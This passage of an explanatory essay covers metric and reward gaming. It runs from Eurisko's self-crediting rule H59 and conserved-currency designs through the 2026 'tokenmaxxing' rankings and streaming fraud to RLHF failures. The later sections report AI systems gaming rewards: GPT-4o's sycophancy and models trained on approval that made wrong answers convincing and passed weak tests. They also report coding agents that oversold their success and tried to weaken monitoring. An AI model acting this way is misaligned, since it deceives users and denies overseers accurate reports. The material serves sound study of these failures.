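Few people besides Lenat saw Eurisko at work. White_Flame notes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and avoided technical details of its implementation in his papers. Researchers disagreed about AM. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed it, though he thought it unusual that Lenat had kept trying to explain and fix its problems. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results.

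Lenat himself concluded that AM had benefited from a close relationship between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language he used. Small changes to a Lisp program often happened to produce a meaningful mathematical idea. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, argues from this that researchers should not rely only on an observer's impression of novelty, but should also remove parts of a discovery system and measure what it can still do.

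These doubts concern Eurisko's achievements more than its faults. Lenat had little reason to invent a story in which his program fooled him, and the mechanism he describes is simple. The story is still an anecdote, and he did not report how often such rules appeared.

In November 2023, White_Flame found the code for both programs in a public archive of old Stanford files, which had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revived Lisp system. People can now look for rules like H59 in new runs, but seveno4 provides only instructions for running the program, not results.

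### Why banning self-credit is not enough

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, gave the most detailed analysis of what had gone wrong. They treated Eurisko as an ecosystem in which rules compete for processing time, and compared it with animal ecosystems and markets. In each, they looked for strategies that rivals could not displace once those strategies were common. They concluded that the winning strategy in Eurisko was self-reward. A rule's rating gave it a claim on the computer's time, and rules could also assign ratings, so a rule could increase its claim simply by raising its own rating. Miller and Drexler called this parasitism because such rules used resources and returned nothing of value.

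Even if a program forbids rules to raise their own ratings, they can still raise each other's. Suppose that rules A, B and C start with ratings of zero. In every round, A adds 10 points to B's rating, B adds 10 to C's, and C adds 10 to A's. None of them breaks the ban, but each gains 10 points a round for as long as the program runs.

This leaves less computer time for other rules. Suppose a fourth rule has earned 100 points through useful work, and the computer divides its time in proportion to points. After 10 rounds, A, B and C have 100 points each, so the useful rule gets a quarter of the time. After 100 rounds, they have 1,000 each, and it gets about 3 percent.

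A rule can also inflate its rating more subtly, by passing resources to a judge that favours it. Suppose two rules with equal influence act as judges, and one rates a third rule at 900 while the other rates it at 100, for an average of 500. If the third rule can triple the favourable judge's influence by passing it some resources, the weighted average rises to 700, even though neither judge has changed its rating. This can happen without planning, because a rule that happens to strengthen a judge that favours it will gain influence and spread.

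Lenat's solution was to protect part of the code. Miller and Drexler objected that this can stop parasites only if it protects every rule that assigns value. If all those rules are protected, the program cannot improve its standards of judgement or adapt them to new circumstances. Much of the reason for replacing AM with Eurisko was to let those standards develop.

### A currency that rules cannot create

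Miller and Drexler proposed restricting the creation of value instead of freezing the judges. In their design, rules pay for processing time and for each other's services with a conserved currency. Whatever one rule pays, another receives, and no rule can create money. New money comes only from people or programs outside the system that request something from it.

Suppose A, B and C now start with 20 coins each and continue to pay each other 10 coins a round. Each also pays the computer a processing fee of 1 coin a round.

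| Round | Points each, if rules can create points | Coins each, if the currency is conserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 0 |

The payments between the three rules cancel out, so only the fees change the group's total. The group starts with 60 coins and loses 3 a round, so unless an outsider pays, it goes broke after 20 rounds without anyone having to identify the parasites. Larger payments would make the rules look busier but wouldn't help them survive any longer. Neither would a longer chain or a secret arrangement with a judge inside the group, because no pattern of payments within a group can raise its total.

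A rule that creates other rules can still profit in this design. Each rule charges its users enough to cover its costs plus a royalty for its creators. If several rules helped create a rule, they split its royalty by prior agreement. H59 could not gain by adding its name to a list, because it would need a share in the real creators' agreement.

Some code must still be protected. If rules could edit their own balances as easily as H59 edited the list of discoverers, the currency would be as easy to inflate as Worth. Miller and Drexler wanted the system to enforce ownership and the money supply as strictly as physical laws. This protected code has the advantage of not specifying which rules are good, so judgments about them can keep changing.

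### What the currency leaves unsolved

Conserved money does not prevent fraud, in which a seller persuades a buyer to pay for something worthless. Miller and Drexler thought no general rule could prevent it, since the rule would have to recognise every possible promise and determine whether the seller had kept it. They relied on buyers to be wary, and expected dishonest sellers to do well only until such buyers became common.

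In a simulation supporting this, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Programs that always cheated flourished while naive partners were common, but died out once these became scarce and most other programs retaliated.

Whether a seller profits from cheating depends on how often buyers check. Suppose an honest analysis costs a seller 5 coins to produce, a worthless imitation costs 1 coin, and either sells for 10. A buyer makes up to 10 purchases from the same seller but leaves for good after discovering a fake. An honest seller earns 50 coins. If the buyer checks one in five purchases at random, a dishonest seller earns about 40 coins on average. If the buyer checks only one in ten, the dishonest seller earns about 59, so fraud is more profitable. Miller and Drexler suggested that agencies could reduce the cost of checking by collecting information about sellers' reputations.

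Programs can also misreport how much of a shared resource they need. Suppose two programs each need 50 hours on a computer that has 100 hours available. If the operator divides the hours in proportion to requests, a program that asks for 150 hours gets 75, while one that asks for the 50 it needs gets only 25. If the operator charges 1 coin an hour, the program that exaggerates pays 25 coins for 25 hours it doesn't need.

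The price deters exaggeration only if the program loses something by paying it. Miller and Drexler point out that a program does not suffer when it goes broke. Bankruptcy therefore matters only because the program stops running. If the operator refills every account each morning, the program again loses nothing by exaggerating. It may even gain by wasting hours if the operator bases tomorrow's budget on today's spending. Miller and Drexler describe a similar incentive in government agencies, which risk budget cuts if they achieve their goals too cheaply.

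They were also wary of letting programs vote on such matters. If each program had one vote, there would be an incentive to create many otherwise useless voters, much as people create fake accounts to raise a count.

The hardest problem is that the outside payer may reward the wrong thing. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that the system will select for rules that meet the payer's criteria, whatever these are. Suppose the company with the support chatbot pays 1 coin for each closed ticket. A, B and C can cover their fees by closing three tickets a round without solving any of them, and a fourth closure gives them a profit. The currency guarantees that someone outside has paid for the group's work, but the payment may still depend on a poor proxy. An outside payer does have a simpler job than Eurisko's internal judges, because it assesses only the final results and the rules divide the credit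 among themselves.

### An economy of programs

Miller and Drexler described many of their conclusions as hypotheses to test. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested some of the same principles with Hayek, a system of many small programs, or agents, each with its own wealth. Under Hayek's two main rules, everything had an owner, who could lose it only by agreeing to sell it, and agents could not create money by trading with each other.

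The agents worked on puzzles, and one agent at a time owned the whole puzzle. The system repeatedly auctioned it. In each auction, every agent worked out its next moves and bid what it estimated the result would be worth, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder paid the previous owner, made its moves, and then collected the winning bid in the next auction, plus any reward for solving the puzzle.

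For example, suppose agent A buys a puzzle for 6 coins, makes some progress, and sells it to B for 8. B makes more progress and sells it to C for 9, and C solves it and collects a reward of 10. A gains 2 coins, and B and C gain 1 each. If B had made the puzzle harder, so that C would pay only 3 coins, B would have lost 5. An agent that overestimates its contribution also loses money, because it has to pay what it bids.

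Rich agents created modified copies of themselves and received a share of the copies' profits. Agents also paid a small tax on the computing they used, and the system removed any agent whose wealth fell below its starting capital.

The main test was Blocks World, in which the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks. It received a reward only if it copied the whole stack correctly and then declared it finished. The agents started as random code and trained on gradually larger puzzles. In the best run, they solved almost 90 percent of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single puzzle. Some cleared away wrong blocks, many more added correct ones, and a few specialised in declaring the puzzle finished.

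This result depended on Baum and Durdanovic's hand-written function for counting how many blocks were already correct. Without it, one version of Hayek solved puzzles with stacks of about 50 blocks. A version with an extra instruction learned to construct the counting function exactly, but ran so slowly that after a week it could consistently solve only 20-block puzzles. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried still did worse. On an easier version of the task, a neural network reached eight blocks with the function and four without it.

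When Baum and Durdanovic relaxed the rules, performance collapsed. In one experiment, they chose the winner of each auction at random, with higher bidders more likely to win. An owner who bid 9 coins to keep the puzzle could then lose it to a rival who bid 1 coin. If they were the only two bidders, this would happen one time in ten. With everything else unchanged, these runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. This is strong evidence that secure ownership mattered in Hayek.

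Baum and Durdanovic also let agents create money in various ways. The agents learned to exploit each one instead of solving the hard puzzles, as Miller and Drexler would have predicted. Baum and Durdanovic give no scores for these runs, so it is hard to judge how severe the effect was. They found that money could also disappear too quickly. Unless the tax on computing was very small, the economy collapsed until its agents were little better than random.

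Hayek had two advantages that many systems lack. Its agents had no instruction for editing their own accounts, so an agent like H59 could not write itself a larger balance. The reward was also hard to game, because the program could compare the two stacks block by block. The experiments support Miller and Drexler's solution for dividing credit within a system, but they don't test what happens when the reward from outside the system is based on a weak proxy.

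Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version closer to Eurisko, in which specialised agents created or modified others. These creators earned money only if the agents they had produced, or those agents' own creations, made a profit. After a week, this version did 30 to 50 percent better than a comparison run that used random changes in place of the creators' work. The creators had learned something useful about making good agents, but they used so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler version of Hayek.

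## How do automated agents inflate usage figures?

People deliberately cause most inflated usage figures, whereas Eurisko's rule H59 took credit for the system's discoveries without being told to. An employee wants to look keen on AI, a musician wants royalties, or a developer wants a product to seem popular, and each tells software to generate activity. The person is optimising the count, and the agent makes the activity easy to generate because it can run all night and one person can run hundreds of copies.

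An AI system can learn to inflate usage without being told to, for example if developers reward a chatbot for prolonging conversations. In the best-documented cases, however, people instructed the agents to do it. Retraining an agent that only follows instructions would achieve little, but a price or a fine can deter its owner.

### The token rankings of 2026

A *token* is the unit of text that language models read and write, about three-quarters of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. In early 2026, several large technology companies treated employees' token use as a sign of how well they had adopted AI. Some employees began using tokens just to raise their count, which people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing".

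At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered roughly 85,000 staff and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. That is about 700 million tokens per employee. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that this usage would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. He assumed Meta had a discount but thought the bill could still exceed $100 million.

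Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had encouraged heavy use, telling Forbes that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive as a result. Even if that is true of one engineer, others wouldn't necessarily become more productive by using more tokens. Assuming they would is the same mistake as training a model to add citations without doing the research behind them. Meta took the ranking down in April, soon after the news site The Information reported on it. Bosworth later told staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind", according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*.

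Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and it tracked their token consumption. In May, some employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were raising their token counts by automating unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several said they suspected that managers looked at them anyway. Soon afterwards, Amazon closed KiroRank, an informal ranking that employees had built.

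The companies' reactions are better documented than the gaming itself. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and that a spokesperson confirmed the ranking had closed. Amazon said in its internal announcement, however, that the ranking had closed because it had achieved its goal of getting people to use the tools. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost.

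Almost all the evidence of padding comes from anonymous staff. Some of it is gossip about colleagues, but some people admitted to doing it themselves, which is more convincing. An Amazon employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained about the employee's low AI use. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely Orosz about asking an AI model questions that the documentation already answered and having it build prototypes only to throw them away. The accounts from different companies are consistent enough to establish that padding happened, but they don't show what share of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was waste.

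The engineer at Microsoft wanted only to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top a ranking. At Salesforce, staff could see each other's spending, and an engineer there said many people aimed for slightly above the average. When everyone does this, usage can rise indefinitely. If everyone starts at 100 tokens a week and each week aims for 5 percent above the previous week's average, the average passes 160 after ten weeks, even though nobody has more work to do.

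Whether all of this was gaming depends on what the companies wanted. If they wanted reluctant staff to try the tools, even a pointless prompt was a small step towards that. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the real aim was to collect records of people using AI and train Meta's own coding models on them, though records of deliberately useless work would make poor training data.

### How the companies changed course

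The rankings ended more because of cost than embarrassment. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had exceeded its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by April. Its chief operating officer said gains were not matching the extra spending. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per developer, Quartz reports. In a June memo to about 6,000 employees, Meta warned that internal AI use would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and announced token budgets from 2027. Adam Mosseri, the head of Meta's Instagram, expected a limit for each engineer within a year or two, according to TechNews' *Meta 預告 AI 成本飆升* (2026).

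In September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI dashboards to evaluate their impact. It also removed "usage of AI" from its review guidelines, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), which relies on reports in The Information and WIRED. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions. Some employees disagreed. Both sides may be sincere, because staff will respond to a number if they merely believe a manager is watching it.

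Amazon has kept its usage metrics. In October it published a memo in which senior engineers called measures such as token usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but argued that the measures of AI use had correlated well with the results that matter. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports no figures for this correlation. It may be real, since teams that deliver more may also use more AI, but Goodhart expected this kind of regularity to weaken under pressure. The memo also usefully suggests checking whether the heaviest tenth of users show matching gains in what they deliver.

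### More code, few more releases

Activity counts can rise much faster than output even if nobody is gaming them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' work changed over the following months.

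The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the increase at each stage of the work after 21 to 30 weeks. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, a *pull request* is a request for other people to review changes and merge them, and a *release* is a version packaged for users.

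| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

With interactive agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines as before but made only 1.2 times as many releases, so each release involved about seven times as many lines. A manager who measured output in lines of code would greatly overestimate the agents' benefit.

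News reports quote two pairs of figures from this research, both from the May 2026 edition. Quartz reports 741 percent more code and 20 percent more releases, which are the figures for interactive agents alone. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reports 180 percent more coding activity, measured in commits, and 30 percent more releases. These figures cover all the tools together and are the sums of the rows in the table.

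The second pair of figures slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases. Autonomous agents add 34 points to the total for commits but nothing to the total for releases, because they cannot release software themselves and the researchers did not estimate any indirect effect. Excluding agents, the figures are 145 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, which is still a large difference.

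The average for interactive agents also combines products with different results. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1 percent or less among those who adopted GitHub's or OpenAI's agent, with wide margins of error. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is better or attracts more skilled developers.

They attribute the shrinking gains mainly to human bottlenecks. If a release takes 10 hours of coding and 10 hours of review, an agent that makes the coding ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, so the developer can make about 80 percent more releases. Even if the coding took no time, releases could only double. Unlike this example, their model lets extra code partly substitute for human effort, but the best fit to the data allows very little substitution.

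Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose by a lasting 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. The rise for interactive agents was much larger, at 109 percent, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of it. AI-written code can be wordy, which may explain part of the increase in lines of code, but not the increase in releases.

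Releases are still not the true aim, because released software may go unused. The researchers looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common in at least three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

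Total GitHub activity has the same weakness as a measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the number of developer accounts grew by 13.7 million in one recent quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million per quarter in 2023 and 2024. It cautions that these figures do not show how much more usable software people produced, or whether coding agents caused the rise.

### Fake plays, downloads and accounts

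People have a stronger incentive to inflate a count when it determines how much they are paid. Music streaming services pay royalties roughly in proportion to plays from a shared pool, so fake plays reduce what other musicians earn. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he once calculated that 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, which would earn about $3,300 a day at half a cent per play.

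Prosecutors say that Smith spread the plays over a vast catalogue because a billion plays of one unknown song would attract attention. AI allegedly let him obtain that many songs cheaply. The streaming service Deezer estimated in June 2025 that up to 70 percent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its platform were fraudulent, although such tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of all plays. The estimate depends on how well Deezer's software recognises both AI music and bots.

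A count can also be worth faking because people trust it. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested a marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on people's own computers. He uploaded a harmless imitation of a malicious add-on, then exploited a flaw in the site to raise the add-on's download count above 4,000. This made it the site's top add-on by download count, and developers in several countries installed it. A criminal could have used the same method to gain access to their computers, without earning anything from the downloads themselves.

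Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened the same month, soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found a flaw that exposed the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The accounts were not necessarily fake, since one person can run many agents, but the figure was a very poor measure of how many people had joined.

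### When faking pays

Suppose a fake unit, such as a play or a download, brings in a gain *g* and costs *c* to produce. If the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, faking pays on average when

g > c + pF.

If each fake play earns 0.4 cents and costs 0.1 cents, the faker makes 0.3 cents per play before penalties. With a 5-cent penalty for each detected play, faking is unprofitable when the chance of detection is above 6 percent, because the expected penalty is then more than 0.3 cents.

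| Chance of detection | Expected penalty per play | Profit on a million fake plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 cents | $3,000 |
| 2% | 0.1 cents | $2,000 |
| 6% | 0.3 cents | $0 |
| 10% | 0.5 cents | −$2,000 |

Deterrence depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Merely deleting fake plays from the count is a weak deterrent, because if the service only takes back the 0.4 cents it paid for each fake it finds, faking remains profitable until the service catches 75 percent of fakes.

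The calculation assumes that the faker keeps the gain and also pays the penalty. If a detected play earns nothing, the threshold falls slightly, to about 5.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that adding more fakes doesn't change the chance of catching each one. But a sudden burst is easier to notice, so a faker has a reason to spread the activity thinly. Cheap AI-generated songs lower *p* by making this easier, and cheap agents lower *c*.

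The same condition explains why the token rankings were so easy to game. For the employee, *c* was close to zero because the employer paid for the tokens, and *F* was close to zero because the companies were asking for more usage. Even a small gain was then enough to make gaming the rankings worthwhile, however likely the employee was to be caught. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz that colleagues could read the top users' prompts and see the waste, but this did not stop it.

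### Making each fake cost more

Charging for use raises *c*. It applies the principle behind Miller and Drexler's conserved currency, that people should have to give up something they would rather keep in order to make a claim. A team that can spend its budget on either tokens or new equipment has a reason not to waste tokens. A cap such as Uber's is weaker. It limits the total waste, but each token is still free to the employee until the limit is near. A minimum has the opposite effect. An engineer at Salesforce described a tool that displayed an expected minimum spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. The engineer said colleagues reached the minimum by asking the coding tools to build products they would never ship.

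Charging for tokens may discourage people from experimenting. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, warned that Amazon's incentives looked unhealthy, but also said that most people won't try something new without an incentive. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) cites a survey in which about 30 percent of developers had little or no trust in AI output. She thinks rankings can help overcome such reluctance, but concludes that they do more harm than good. A company could make tokens free for the first month and charge for them later.

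Another approach is to count only independent payers. Payment alone is a weak safeguard, because a seller can fund the buyers. Suppose a marketplace ranks products by sales and takes a 20 percent commission. A seller who buys a $5 product through a fake customer gets $4 back, so 100 fake sales cost only $100. If the marketplace excludes customers with financial links to the seller, these sales stop counting. But the marketplace then has to trace who funds whom, and its count leaves out people who get real value from free products.

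Luria sees a milder form of this problem among the largest technology companies, which invest in their own suppliers and customers. He calls this "circular activity" but doesn't believe these companies account for a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

Identity checks add a cost per account rather than per play, so their effect depends on how long a fake account stays open. In the example above, an account that makes 636 fake plays a day earns about $1.90 a day after costs. A check that costs the faker $10 per account would stop the scheme if the service closed fake accounts within five days, but an account that lasted a month would earn about $57. Identity checks also reduce honest users' privacy. On a network for agents, they only partly solve the problem because a verified owner may run one agent or a thousand, so the site should also report the number of owners.

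### Random audits

A random audit raises *p*, but only to the extent that the auditor can recognise a fake. If auditors recognise 60 percent of the fakes they examine, a service must examine 10 percent of all plays to reach the 6 percent threshold. It can combine audits with *clawback*, taking back money it has already credited. A penalty of 5 cents for each detected fake equals the royalties on about a dozen other plays. The service can collect the penalty easily only if it has not yet paid that money out, so honest musicians also have to wait for their royalties.

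Honest musicians also risk being falsely accused. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 audited plays are fake, and auditors catch 120 of them but wrongly flag 1 percent of the real plays. They then flag 98 real plays, so about 45 percent of all flagged plays are real. A penalty many times the size of the payment would then be hard to justify without a second check or an appeal. Bots can also play the songs of a musician who has nothing to do with them, so the service needs evidence of who ordered the plays as well as evidence that they were fake.

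### Withholding the tool from a random group

Audits can establish that activity is real, but not that it is useful. To measure usefulness, a company can give an AI tool to a random group of employees, withhold it from the rest, and compare what the two groups produce. Padding token counts doesn't affect the result, because the comparison doesn't use them.

Comparing heavy users with light users would be much less reliable than comparing two groups split at random. Suppose heavy users finish 14 projects a year and light users finish 10. The tool would appear to raise output by 40 percent, but if the heavy users were already finishing 13 before they had it, their output has risen by only about 8 percent. A random split makes the two groups similar from the start, apart from chance differences.

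Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three such experiments on an early autocomplete tool, with a total of 4,867 developers. Those with access completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an increase of about 6 to 46 percent. An experiment with 500 similar developers would have a standard error of about 32 points and could easily miss an effect of this size. Small companies would need to run the experiment for longer, use a less noisy measure or pool their results with others.

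An experiment's result may also not apply to other tools or people. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published by Becker and colleagues in 2025, in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. Agents have improved since then, so neither result is a good guide to the tools of late 2026. During an experiment, the company also gives up any benefit the tool would have brought to the group without it, and it must stop that group from using the tool privately. The company still needs a good measure of the outcome. If it counts completed tasks, employees with the tool may split their work into smaller ones.

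### Usage as a cost signal

Several companies have replaced token counts with measures closer to useful work. Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments", which are meant to capture whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. Salesforce has introduced "Agentic Work Units", which count the work that agents complete. Both are harder to inflate than token counts, but someone still has to decide what is useful or complete, and the support bot's closed tickets could also count as completed work.

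In 2025, Shopify built a ranking of employees by token use to celebrate heavy users, then renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely Orosz that the company cuts off an employee's access if their spending jumps within a day, and restores it if the employee confirms the jump was deliberate. This check has caught runaway agents and revealed faults in Shopify's own systems.

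Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are working on, which would make padding awkward to explain. These conversations take up a senior manager's time, and the account of their success comes from him. He has found cost per token more informative than total spending, because the people with the most expensive tokens tended to be doing more in-depth work. Cost per token could also become a target if Shopify rewarded it, since an employee can raise it by choosing the most expensive model.

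## How do AI systems win approval without helping?

An AI system trained on people's approval can game the metric even when every rating is sincere and nobody involved wants to cheat, because people approve of what seems good at the time and are sometimes wrong. A rating still looks harder to fake than a play or a download, since somebody has to read an answer before approving of it.

### From ratings to behaviour

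A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers usually fit its scores to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the formula predicts that people will choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If people choose the longer of two equally useful answers 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one about 0.4 higher. If they prefer a correct answer to a mistaken one 70 percent of the time, the model learns to score the correct one about 0.85 higher. Padding an answer twice then raises its score almost as much as correcting it, provided each lengthening adds the same amount. Training reinforces any change that raises the predicted score, and padding is usually easier to learn than accuracy.

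Wang and colleagues call traits like length "survivor features", because they survive when training reduces many preferences to one score. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recount in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in 2023 used a reward model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The language model trained against it wrote longer answers of lower quality. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this whole procedure.)

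Flattery wins approval for the same reason. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. It is harder to correct than length, which a developer can measure by counting words. To tell whether "Your plan is excellent" is flattery or a fair assessment, a grader has to judge the plan itself. A user can also approve of the answer within seconds but may need months to discover that the plan was a mistake.

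### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this problem in a widely used product. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

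A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs-ups make up 10 percent of the total reward, the honest reply wins by 7.6 to 6.3. At 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The ranking flips when the weight on thumbs-ups passes about 29 percent.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward had trained the model to raise much the same measures, so the test could not serve as an independent check. Some expert testers said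 the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account is more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment, and notes that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, a test that would have shown how much of the change that reward caused.

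### Goblins

A reward can also favour a feature that nobody had thought of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit that spread through several of its models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. It checked those words only because a safety researcher had noticed them a few times and asked for them to be included.

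The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for sounding nerdy. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher on this reward than outputs for the same task that did not.

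OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company then used some of the models' own outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Those examples mentioned goblins, so the next model learned the habit by imitation as well as from the reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

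OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. Removing a faulty reward is therefore not enough once the outputs it encouraged have entered the training data. This habit was mostly harmless, and engineers could find it by searching for a word. A habit of overpraising users could spread in the same way and be harder to detect.

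### Making wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes models better at their tasks or only better at persuading evaluators. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

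They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table also shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

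| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading it, and its programs were good at passing those tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but an evaluator could easily find its mistake.

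The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result. Training as such does not explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The time limits probably matter. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in the three minutes allowed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hurried checking but weaker evidence about careful review.

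Its 7-billion-parameter models are long out of date. Rogero describes more recent evidence from real use, an August 2026 analysis by the research organisation Transluce of transcripts in which people worked with coding agents. The analysis found high rates of "overselling", where an agent misreports its success, and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It rated nearly 2 percent of the transcripts as severe. The transcripts show that agents mislead users in ordinary work, but not whether training on approval taught them to.

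### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

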